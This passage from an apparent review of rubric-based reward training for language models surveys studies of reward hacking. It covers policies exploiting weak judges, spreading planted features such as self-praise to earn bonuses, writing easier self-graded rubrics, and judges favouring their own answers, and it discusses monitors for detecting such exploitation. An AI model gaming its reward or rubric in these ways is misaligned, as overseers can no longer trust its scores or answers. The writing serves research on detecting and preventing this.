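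When Roy and colleagues kept the reliability condition, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with drops of 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points across the four datasets. Alpha fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, and preference accuracy hardly changed. Without the condition, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and alpha fell to 0.488.

The reliability of these results depends on the checker's accuracy. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers, some from the attacker and some ordinary. The checker flagged 22 answers, and the labellers considered 16 of those exploits, a precision of 72.7%. They found 19 exploits in total, so the checker missed three. Roy and colleagues describe the checker as blind to the score, but its instructions state that a judge gave the answer at least 7, which may make it more likely to flag answers.

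Most of the false alarms were correct answers written in a suspicious style, and the checker's instructions list elaborate formatting and overly formal language as signs of gaming. Some repairs instruct the judge to stop rewarding these same features. A repaired criterion could therefore lower the score of a good but over-formatted answer that the checker would have flagged, which would reduce the measured fool rate without closing a loophole. The same procedure produced both the attacks used to make the repairs and those used to test them, so a new kind of attacker might succeed more often.

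### Searching for loopholes before training

Developers can make the same search part of writing a rubric. A model that writes criteria from a single viewpoint may overlook important requirements. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. An ordinary generated rubric rewards listing all the companies, but an answer that briefly summarises a few famous ones passes it. When the model wrote criteria from five viewpoints, including those of a user and a subject expert, the rubric instead rewarded admitting that the request is impractical and setting a scope.

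The benefit of using five viewpoints did not come only from having more criteria. A small model that both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers identified the better answers in 51.2% of cases on the RewardBench 2 benchmark when it used the combined rubric, compared with 43.9% when it wrote five rubrics from a single viewpoint.

Tkachenko and colleagues use test answers to find criteria missing from a rubric. Their generator writes deliberately weak answers with defects that the current rubric may not cover, and a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists the defects. The generator also writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing. The relevant findings become new criteria.

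Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turn this into a repeated contest between attack and repair. Their simplest example is a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, runs the following steps for each prompt:

1. The attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
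2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the criteria. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the attacking answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The contest lasts at most seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted repair. More than half of the prompts stopped early.

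On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor, which uses an attacker to write flawed answers that satisfy the rubric, raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but weren't meant to be flawed.

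Accuracy rose by 8.6 to 13.4 points on the sets that test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but only by 1.7 to 4.1 points on chat, coding and safety. The repair model has to write the facts needed for grading into the criteria, so on questions with a correct answer the contest may work partly by turning the rubric into an answer key. An answer key would help less with advice or creative writing, where rubric rewards are most needed.

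Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. On five general benchmark measures, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. They raised the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. On the hard part of HealthBench, RubricArmor's rubrics also gave all three models their highest average scores, by margins of 0.6 to 1.5 points.

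These results suggest that the repaired rubrics are better training targets, but they are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Yang and colleagues didn't test the finished rubrics against a new attacker or track how far the training reward rose above an independent measure. The same model wrote, attacked and repaired each rubric and confirmed the defects, so a fault it doesn't detect would survive every round. Yang and colleagues also didn't estimate how much the results would vary between training runs, which matters for margins of about a point. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers in training and GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks, so a policy that learned to get high scores from the first may also have got them from the second.

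## Training experiments with fixed rubrics

Most developers write their rubrics before training begins and leave them unchanged. Training with these fixed rubrics tests the decision inference, the assumption that making high-scoring answers more likely produces a better policy. Some runs have produced large benchmark gains, but others have produced models whose answers look worse than the untrained model's.

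### Gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on direct scores from 1 to 10, which the judge gave each answer without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions.

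The first version of their paper reported the gains as 28% and 13% and listed the underlying scores. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model scored 8.2 before training, 24.9 after training on direct scores and 31.9 after training on rubrics. Training on direct scores, which used no rubric, therefore produced about 70% of the improvement. Training on ratings of each answer against a reference answer, also without a rubric, raised the score to 31.6.

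The score of 31.9 comes from the variant in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating; the weighted formula scored 29.8. On GPQA-Diamond, the formula did slightly worse than direct scoring (33.3% against 34.1%). The overall rating reached 38.6%, but with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across four evaluations. If direct scoring still gave about 34% in the revised paper, a gain of 7% would be about five questions.

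Gunjal and colleagues also compared ways of writing the rubrics, this time training on HealthBench's own prompts and using the overall rating.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Machine-written rubric, prompt only | 32.0 |
| Machine-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the generator a reference answer added 3.9 points. The choice of generator mattered less. Without a reference answer, rubrics from six generators, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1 and 34.2.

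The physicians' rubrics did no better than the machine-written ones, even though physicians' criteria also grade the test, which should have given them an advantage. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the machine-written rubrics were better. What appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2 in another of the paper's comparisons, so results vary by at least that much. Still, the difference is far smaller than the gap of more than 20 points in RubricBench. One likely reason is that the generator worked from expert answers, which supplied much of the medical knowledge it would otherwise have lacked.

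Removing the Pitfall items did not lower the score either, which was 38.4 without them and 37.2 with them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a generator has trouble predicting which mistakes a model will make. Their instructions to the generator may also have contributed, because they required each Pitfall item to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Items of the first type penalise omissions, so they further encourage the policy to add content.

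These HealthBench scores show that training on machine-written rubrics also raises scores on physicians' rubrics, but both kinds of rubric could miss the same faults. Gunjal and colleagues did not run controlled tests for reward hacking.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, who are also at Scale AI and include Gunjal, did run such tests. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that already follows instructions, and used rubrics from RubricHub. They trained it on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They did two runs in each domain that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

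The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, a fifth of all the weak judge's verdicts gave credit that the panel did not give.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejects:

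$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark that criterion as unmet.

The warfarin rubric, for example, has four positive criteria worth 20 points in total. At one checkpoint, the judge credits the policy's answer only with explaining the bleeding risk (5 points). At the next, it also credits the answer with recommending the emergency department (10), listing the warning signs (3) and advising against aspirin and ibuprofen (2). But the answer recommends the emergency department only if symptoms appear, and all three panel members reject that item. The exploitation rate is therefore 10 of the 15 newly credited points, or 67%. The training reward rises from 0.25 to 1.00, but under the panel's verdicts it would rise only to 0.50. The measure is cautious,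 because the rate would have been zero if even one panel member had accepted the item.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

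The rising rate alone doesn't prove that the policy learned to exploit the judge. Real improvements become rarer late in training, so random errors could make up a growing share of new credit even without exploitation. The panel's total scores are stronger evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, and then fell to 27.7 at step 450. Under the strong judge, it ended at 31.6.

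Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. The weak judge had a macro-F1 score of 76 out of 100 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members, who scored between 79 and 81. Some of the credit that counts as exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be correct, although three models from different companies are less likely to all be wrong than one model is.

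### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. An example would be crediting "advises against aspirin and ibuprofen" when the answer mentions only aspirin.
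- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. An answer that calls a head injury on warfarin "potentially serious" might get credit for explaining the risk of bleeding in the skull.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely. It might accept general advice to "seek medical care" as advice to go to an emergency department now.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same types of error instead of new ones. The similar shares could partly reflect GPT-5.4's tendencies, since that model described every case and was also part of the panel.

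Developers could probably prevent many errors in the first group by keeping each criterion to one behaviour.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They place the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

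$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, which is closer to zero when the model assigns the text a higher probability. If $\ell$ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without a rubric, the kind of answer it would write with one.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both improve during training will usually correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the runs with the weak judge had gone on too long.

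Much of what the model learned from training on rubrics was probably which content they tend to reward. In the same measurements, when the untrained model could see the rubric, the panel gave its answers an average reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. The model could therefore already meet most of the criteria when it knew what they were. In the runs with the weak judge, no trained policy came close to those figures without seeing the rubric.

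The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it is measured against the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

### When better judging doesn't help

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from that medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubrics. The panel also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

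| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics themselves favoured answers that the panel otherwise considered worse. Errors by the training judge can't explain this conflict, because the panel applied the rubrics in the first comparison.

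Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something (presence criteria) carried 90.2% of the total weight. Almost half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%). The share of fault-avoidance criteria that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

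In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation. The rubrics mostly measured completeness, but a good medical answer is also accurate, relevant and easy to use. An extra paragraph could earn points and rarely lost any, so training put little pressure on the policy to leave anything out. The pattern also resembles the reallocation that inflates school test scores.

Factual correctness may have dropped because the trained model made more claims, since the rating scale counts mistakes. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets 5, and an answer with three or four gets 3. If a policy writes three times as many claims and the same share of them are wrong, its rating falls. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). The trained model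 may therefore have been about as accurate per claim as before, although a patient who reads the whole answer would still see more false statements.

The panel without rubrics was not neutral either, because its instructions in effect gave it a general rubric that penalises what the RubricHub rubrics ignore. The instructions defined each quality and told the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That seems a sensible standard for medical advice, but physicians might weigh completeness and brevity differently, and no physicians compared these answers.

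A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. According to GPT-5.4's ratings alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly addresses this by reporting a similar reversal on criteria written by physicians, across three runs with different random seeds. It is less certain that presence criteria explain the decline. Answers grew longer while they met more of these criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on reweighted rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

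### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge's faults are mixed together and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a fault of their own to the reward. One judge graded each answer against its rubric to give the "clean" reward. Another checked for a single feature, and the policy received a bonus of 0.5 whenever that feature was present.

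Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with a bonus for one of four features in each run. The features were particular words, kindly closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when the gap between total and clean reward had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

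| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kindly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature occurred more often in good answers (above 1) or in poor ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. Features that rarely accompanied good answers took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, but six runs are too few to establish this. A feature's rarity could also produce a similar pattern, because GRPO can't reinforce a feature that appears in none of a group's answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two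 runs without exploitation.

Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

The damage depended on which feature earned the bonus. Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered it to 36.1. HealthBench's expert rubrics therefore did not protect the policy from a biased judge.

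*Rubric Dropout* argues that a judge with a fixed bias can't make the training reward rise while a better judge's score falls. This is true if the judge adds the same amount to every answer. In these experiments, only answers with the feature received the fixed bonus, so the gap between the two scores widened as the policy used the feature more often.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from the training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not to the clean reward or the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed which feature had spread, and searched for the step where the spread began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the run with the fixed format. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on which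 of four models it used. A simpler monitor that read three examples at each of 16 checkpoints missed the problem in three of the six runs, with or without access to the rewards.

The comparison included only the six runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also leave visible traces, such as a closing sentence in which the model praises its answer. An agent that looks for new patterns might not notice a policy that has stopped giving important advice. The bonus isn't typical of real judges either, since half a point on a scale from 0 to 1 is a very large bias. The clean reward also has some error, differing from two of the researchers' scores by 0.095 on average.

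### Why some runs succeed and others fail

Gunjal and colleagues report gains and Mahmoud and colleagues found a decline, but the policies they trained may be similar. In the medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose by 47% over the untrained model. The panel also compared answers to HealthBench's own prompts. In the 718 comparisons that had a clear winner both with and without the rubrics, the trained model won 68% with them and 43% without them. Its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A large gain on HealthBench can therefore accompany a small loss of overall quality, and Gunjal and colleagues did not check for such a loss by comparing their trained policies' answers without rubrics.

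The policy in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments also had more room to improve. It started from a model with no instruction training and a HealthBench score of 8.2, so almost any sensible reward would have taught it to give fuller answers. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues started from already scored 21.4. Mahmoud and colleagues also used longer rubrics, with about 26 criteria per prompt against 7.5 in the main runs of Gunjal and colleagues, so their policy could meet more criteria by writing more.

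The best evidence for machine-written rubrics comes from human experts. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan research projects. Another model extracted research goals from published papers and wrote ten rubric criteria for each. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria.

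The result is more surprising because the judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. A closely related Qwen model had the lowest agreement with the panel among the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, at 62% in medicine. But Goel and colleagues added two safeguards. They penalised any plan above a strict length limit, because early runs had produced much longer plans. The judge also had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines before crediting a criterion. These required, among other things, a specific solution with no overlooked flaws, so a plan couldn't earn credit simply by mentioning a topic. Experiments without the criteria or without the guidelines indicated that both contributed to the gains.

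A smaller human comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, annotators who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the untrained one on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. The annotators were not experts, so they could have missed the kind of factual errors that matter in medicine.

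The effect of training may also depend on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in dialogue and creative writing, and they disagreed about science. Extra detail may improve a story, but it can bury urgent advice in a medical answer. Goel and colleagues worked in a different field from Mahmoud and colleagues, but they also used a length limit, general guidelines and a different policy, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference prevented the decline.

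## Training experiments in which the model writes its own rubric

A policy that writes its own rubric can raise its reward by writing easier criteria, whereas with a fixed rubric it can do so only through its answers. Suppose a policy answers the question about the father on warfarin twice and gives the dangerous Answer B both times. It writes the full rubric the first time and the shortened one, which leaves out the emergency department, the second time. The rewards are 0.10 and 1.00, so in a group of two the advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore makes the shortened rubric more likely, although the advice was the same.

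Errors can also go undetected when the same model writes both the answer and the rubric. A policy that can't explain why a head injury is dangerous for someone on warfarin may give bad advice, write a rubric that the advice satisfies and, if it is also the judge, give the advice a high score. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were far less accurate with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, even when no model was being trained. Developers therefore try to base the reward partly on something the policy doesn't control, such as a reference rubric, a separate judge or a set of correct answers.

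### Writing the rubric before the answer

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a rubric and then an answer in a single output. They first trained it to imitate examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning on 27,000 prompts from *OpenRubrics*, with a separately trained model as the judge. The reference rubrics came with the prompts and were also written by a model, although Yu and colleagues call them "golden".

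The full reward combines three scores:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{reference}}+0.5\,R_{\text{own}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}},\qquad R_{\text{format}}=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

The first two scores measure how well the answer meets the reference rubric and the policy's own rubric. The third, the format score, guards against trivial rubrics and depends on $n$, the number of criteria the policy writes. A rubric with ten criteria gets the full format score, one with seven gets 0.4, and one with five or fewer gets zero. This stops the policy from writing a single easy criterion, but a rubric of ten easy criteria still gets the full format score.

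Yu and colleagues compared training on each rubric alone with training on both. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and InfoBench tests instruction following more broadly. The last column shows how accurately another model judged answers on RewardBench 2 using rubrics written by the trained policy.

| Rubric used for the reward | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average | Judge's accuracy with the policy's rubrics |
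|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.00 | 19.05 | 79.60 | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Reference only | 64.87 | 23.13 | 82.44 | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Own only | 64.69 | 25.85 | 80.98 | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 65.61 | 24.83 | 83.20 | 57.88 | 73.63 |

Training on the policy's own rubric worked about as well as training on the reference, with a difference on IFEval of one prompt out of 541. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with its own rubric, averaging 43.21 on IFEval and IFBench, compared with 39.55 with the reference and 41.48 with both.

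Much of the benefit came from having the model write a rubric before answering. When Yu and colleagues trained the 8B model with rewards based on the reference rubrics but let it reason freely before answering, it averaged 54.01. Having it write a rubric first, with the same reward, raised the average to 56.81. Adding the model's own rubric to the reward raised it by only another 1.07 points.

The rubrics got worse when the policy trained on them alone. A judge using them was 3.6 points less accurate than before reinforcement learning, and less accurate than with rubrics from the original base model (71.26). Yu and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become cues for the policy's writing instead of general standards. Easier or vaguer criteria could also have caused the drop.

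They also say the own-rubric reward makes answers more consistent with the policy's rubrics. On IFBench, the consistency score rose from 60.15 to 75.45 after training on the policy's own rubric. But it rose to 75.12 after training on the reference alone, so the own-rubric reward can explain little of the increase.

These tasks favour self-written rubrics because the prompts state most of the requirements, which the policy can copy into its rubric. The question about the father, by contrast, doesn't mention an emergency department. The best results also came after only about 90 training steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, the reference panel's reward started to fall only after step 250, so a short run may end before a policy learns to exploit its own rubric.

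### Keeping criteria that accompany correct answers

A developer can check self-written criteria against correct answers where those exist. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics. Their policy makes eight attempts at a problem. It then takes a second role, in which it reads an attempt and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, fixed judge applies them. A criterion counts as valid only if it passes two tests:

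$$\text{corr}(v_k,z)>0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\text{std}(v_k)>0$$

Here $v_k$ lists the verdicts on criterion $k$ for the eight attempts, and $z$ records which attempts reached the correct final answer. The first test requires that attempts meeting the criterion tend to be correct. The second removes criteria that every attempt meets or every attempt fails.

Educational testers have long used the first test, which they call item–criterion correlation. In their usage, the "criterion" is an outside measure of success, such as later job performance, and a line in the rubric is an "item". The discrimination statistic described earlier compares an item only with the rest of the test, so a rubric whose lines all reward the same irrelevant habit could score well on it. Correlating each line with correct answers would expose such a rubric.

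But eight attempts give a noisy estimate of the correlation. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The correlation will exceed 0.2 if at least three of the four that meet the criterion are correct, which has a probability of 17/70, or about 24%. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can qualify.

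The policy earns one reward for its answers, based on whether they are correct and how well they meet the valid criteria, and another for its rubrics, based mainly on the share of criteria that are valid. When Sheng and colleagues removed the validity reward, the criteria became increasingly easy for the policy to meet, and their average correlation with correctness stayed flat. With the validity reward, the correlation rose and the criteria became harder to meet. This is direct evidence that self-written criteria can become easier during training and that an outside check can prevent this.

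Adding the rubrics improved average accuracy modestly over training on correct answers alone, by 1.3 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 4B model. The 8B model gained 0.8 to 2.7 points on six of seven benchmarks and lost 1.8 points on the medical one. Its largest gain, 2.7 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, equals less than one of the competition's 30 questions.

Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on the rubric score with no direct reward for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, while the accuracy of a policy trained on random scores did not. But correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can train itself without correct answers.

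Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the method works where answers can't be checked, which is where developers most need rubrics. An expert could rate eight answers to each prompt instead, but that would require at least some of the labour that machine-written rubrics are meant to save.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains a separate rubric writer alongside the policy. The writer earns a reward when a fixed judge using the writer's rubric correctly ranks pairs of the policy's answers. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes both the answers and the criteria, but a set of base rubrics, the judge, and the model that checks new criteria stay fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also trains its rubric generator alongside the policy, so that the criteria continue to separate the policy's answers as those answers improve.

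Changes in the wording of criteria are weaker evidence. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that were mere labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9% during training, and the share naming a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. More specific criteria are easier to apply, but an expected value can be wrong, and these statistics don't measure how well the rewards distinguish between answers.

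### The trained policy as the next rubric writer

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) based the rubrics on documents. Their model searches for evidence about each question and turns what it finds into about ten criteria. After training on 1,000 prompts with these rubrics, the model writes new rubrics for the same prompts and trains again.

The table shows the results for an 8B model, averaged over three benchmarks of research and search tasks and three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The "fresh start" row comes from a control in which Mei and colleagues trained the original model on the third round's rubrics alone.

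| Training | Research and search | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Own rubrics, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| Own rubrics, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| Own rubrics, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |
| Round 3 rubrics, fresh start | 49.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5's rubrics, one round | 51.3 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on multiple-choice questions came in the first round. The research scores rose slowly, and one round with GPT-5's rubrics raised them more than three rounds with the model's own did.

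Mei and colleagues retrained the original model with the third set of rubrics and conclude that the rubrics' quality, not the extra training, produced the gains. This control does show that the third set works well on its own. But the first round also began from the original model, so the two runs can be compared directly. The model trained with the third set scored one point higher on research tasks and 0.4 points lower on multiple choice. Each benchmark score rests on at most 400 questions, so differences this small could be chance, and the rubrics may not have improved much between the first round and the third.

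Mei and colleagues then deliberately continued for five rounds with a 30B model:

| Round | Average training reward | Research and search | Rewards of 0 or at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 24.9% |
| 5 | 0.19 | Training collapsed | 76.7% |

By the fourth round, the reward had nearly tripled and the model was writing fluent text that did not address the question. In the fifth, the four answers in each group became almost identical, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

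The rising reward is hard to interpret because the rubrics changed every round. The policy could have written easier criteria, learned to meet them superficially, or both. Grading every round's answers with the first round's rubrics would help separate these explanations.

The collapse would have looked much milder to a developer who tracked only ResearchQA, which measures how many rubric items an answer covers. Between the third and fourth rounds, the ResearchQA score fell by 19%, from 72.1 to 58.3. Scores on the two benchmarks that don't use lists of rubric items each fell by 88%, from 42.1 to 5.1 and from 39.0 to 4.8.

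Mei and colleagues propose stopping training when the share of extreme rewards exceeds 15% and is more than twice the previous round's share. This would have stopped the 30B run after round three, one round before the collapse. They say the rule also works for a 14B model, whose research score fell from 51.2 to 49.2 in round three. But they report that this model's share was 2.6% in round two and then rose 2.4-fold, to about 6%, well below the 15% threshold. They also chose the rule after seeing these runs, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

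Searching for evidence did not prevent factual errors either. In one prompt, a neurologist asked about preventing stroke in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The first round's rubric gave credit for recommending that warfarin overlap with a newer blood thinner, which guidelines don't support. The second round's rubric replaced this criterion with correct dosing rules. Mei and colleagues present the case as self-correction without supervision. But the first round's rubric had already offered reward for the bad advice, and one example can't show whether later rounds correct more errors than they introduce.

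### Judges that grade their own answers

A policy, or a closely related model, may also act as the judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether explicit criteria stop a judge from favouring its own work. They had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge their own and one another's answers, then measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

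Programs determined the correct verdicts for IFEval and for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. HealthBench has no answer key, so the majority vote of five judges was used as the correct verdict. The table includes GPT-5 and those five judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
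| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's 95% interval, for example, ran from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence is stronger on LiveCodeBench, where eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, but the two rates it compares are probably small, because GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right.

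Better programmers also make subtler mistakes, which any judge might miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared answers within four groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, where the interval included 1.

Some of what remains may be shared error rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem writes faulty code, and may misread the problem in the same way when it judges that code. Shared error would be the more serious problem for a policy that grades itself, because hiding which model wrote the answer would not fix it.

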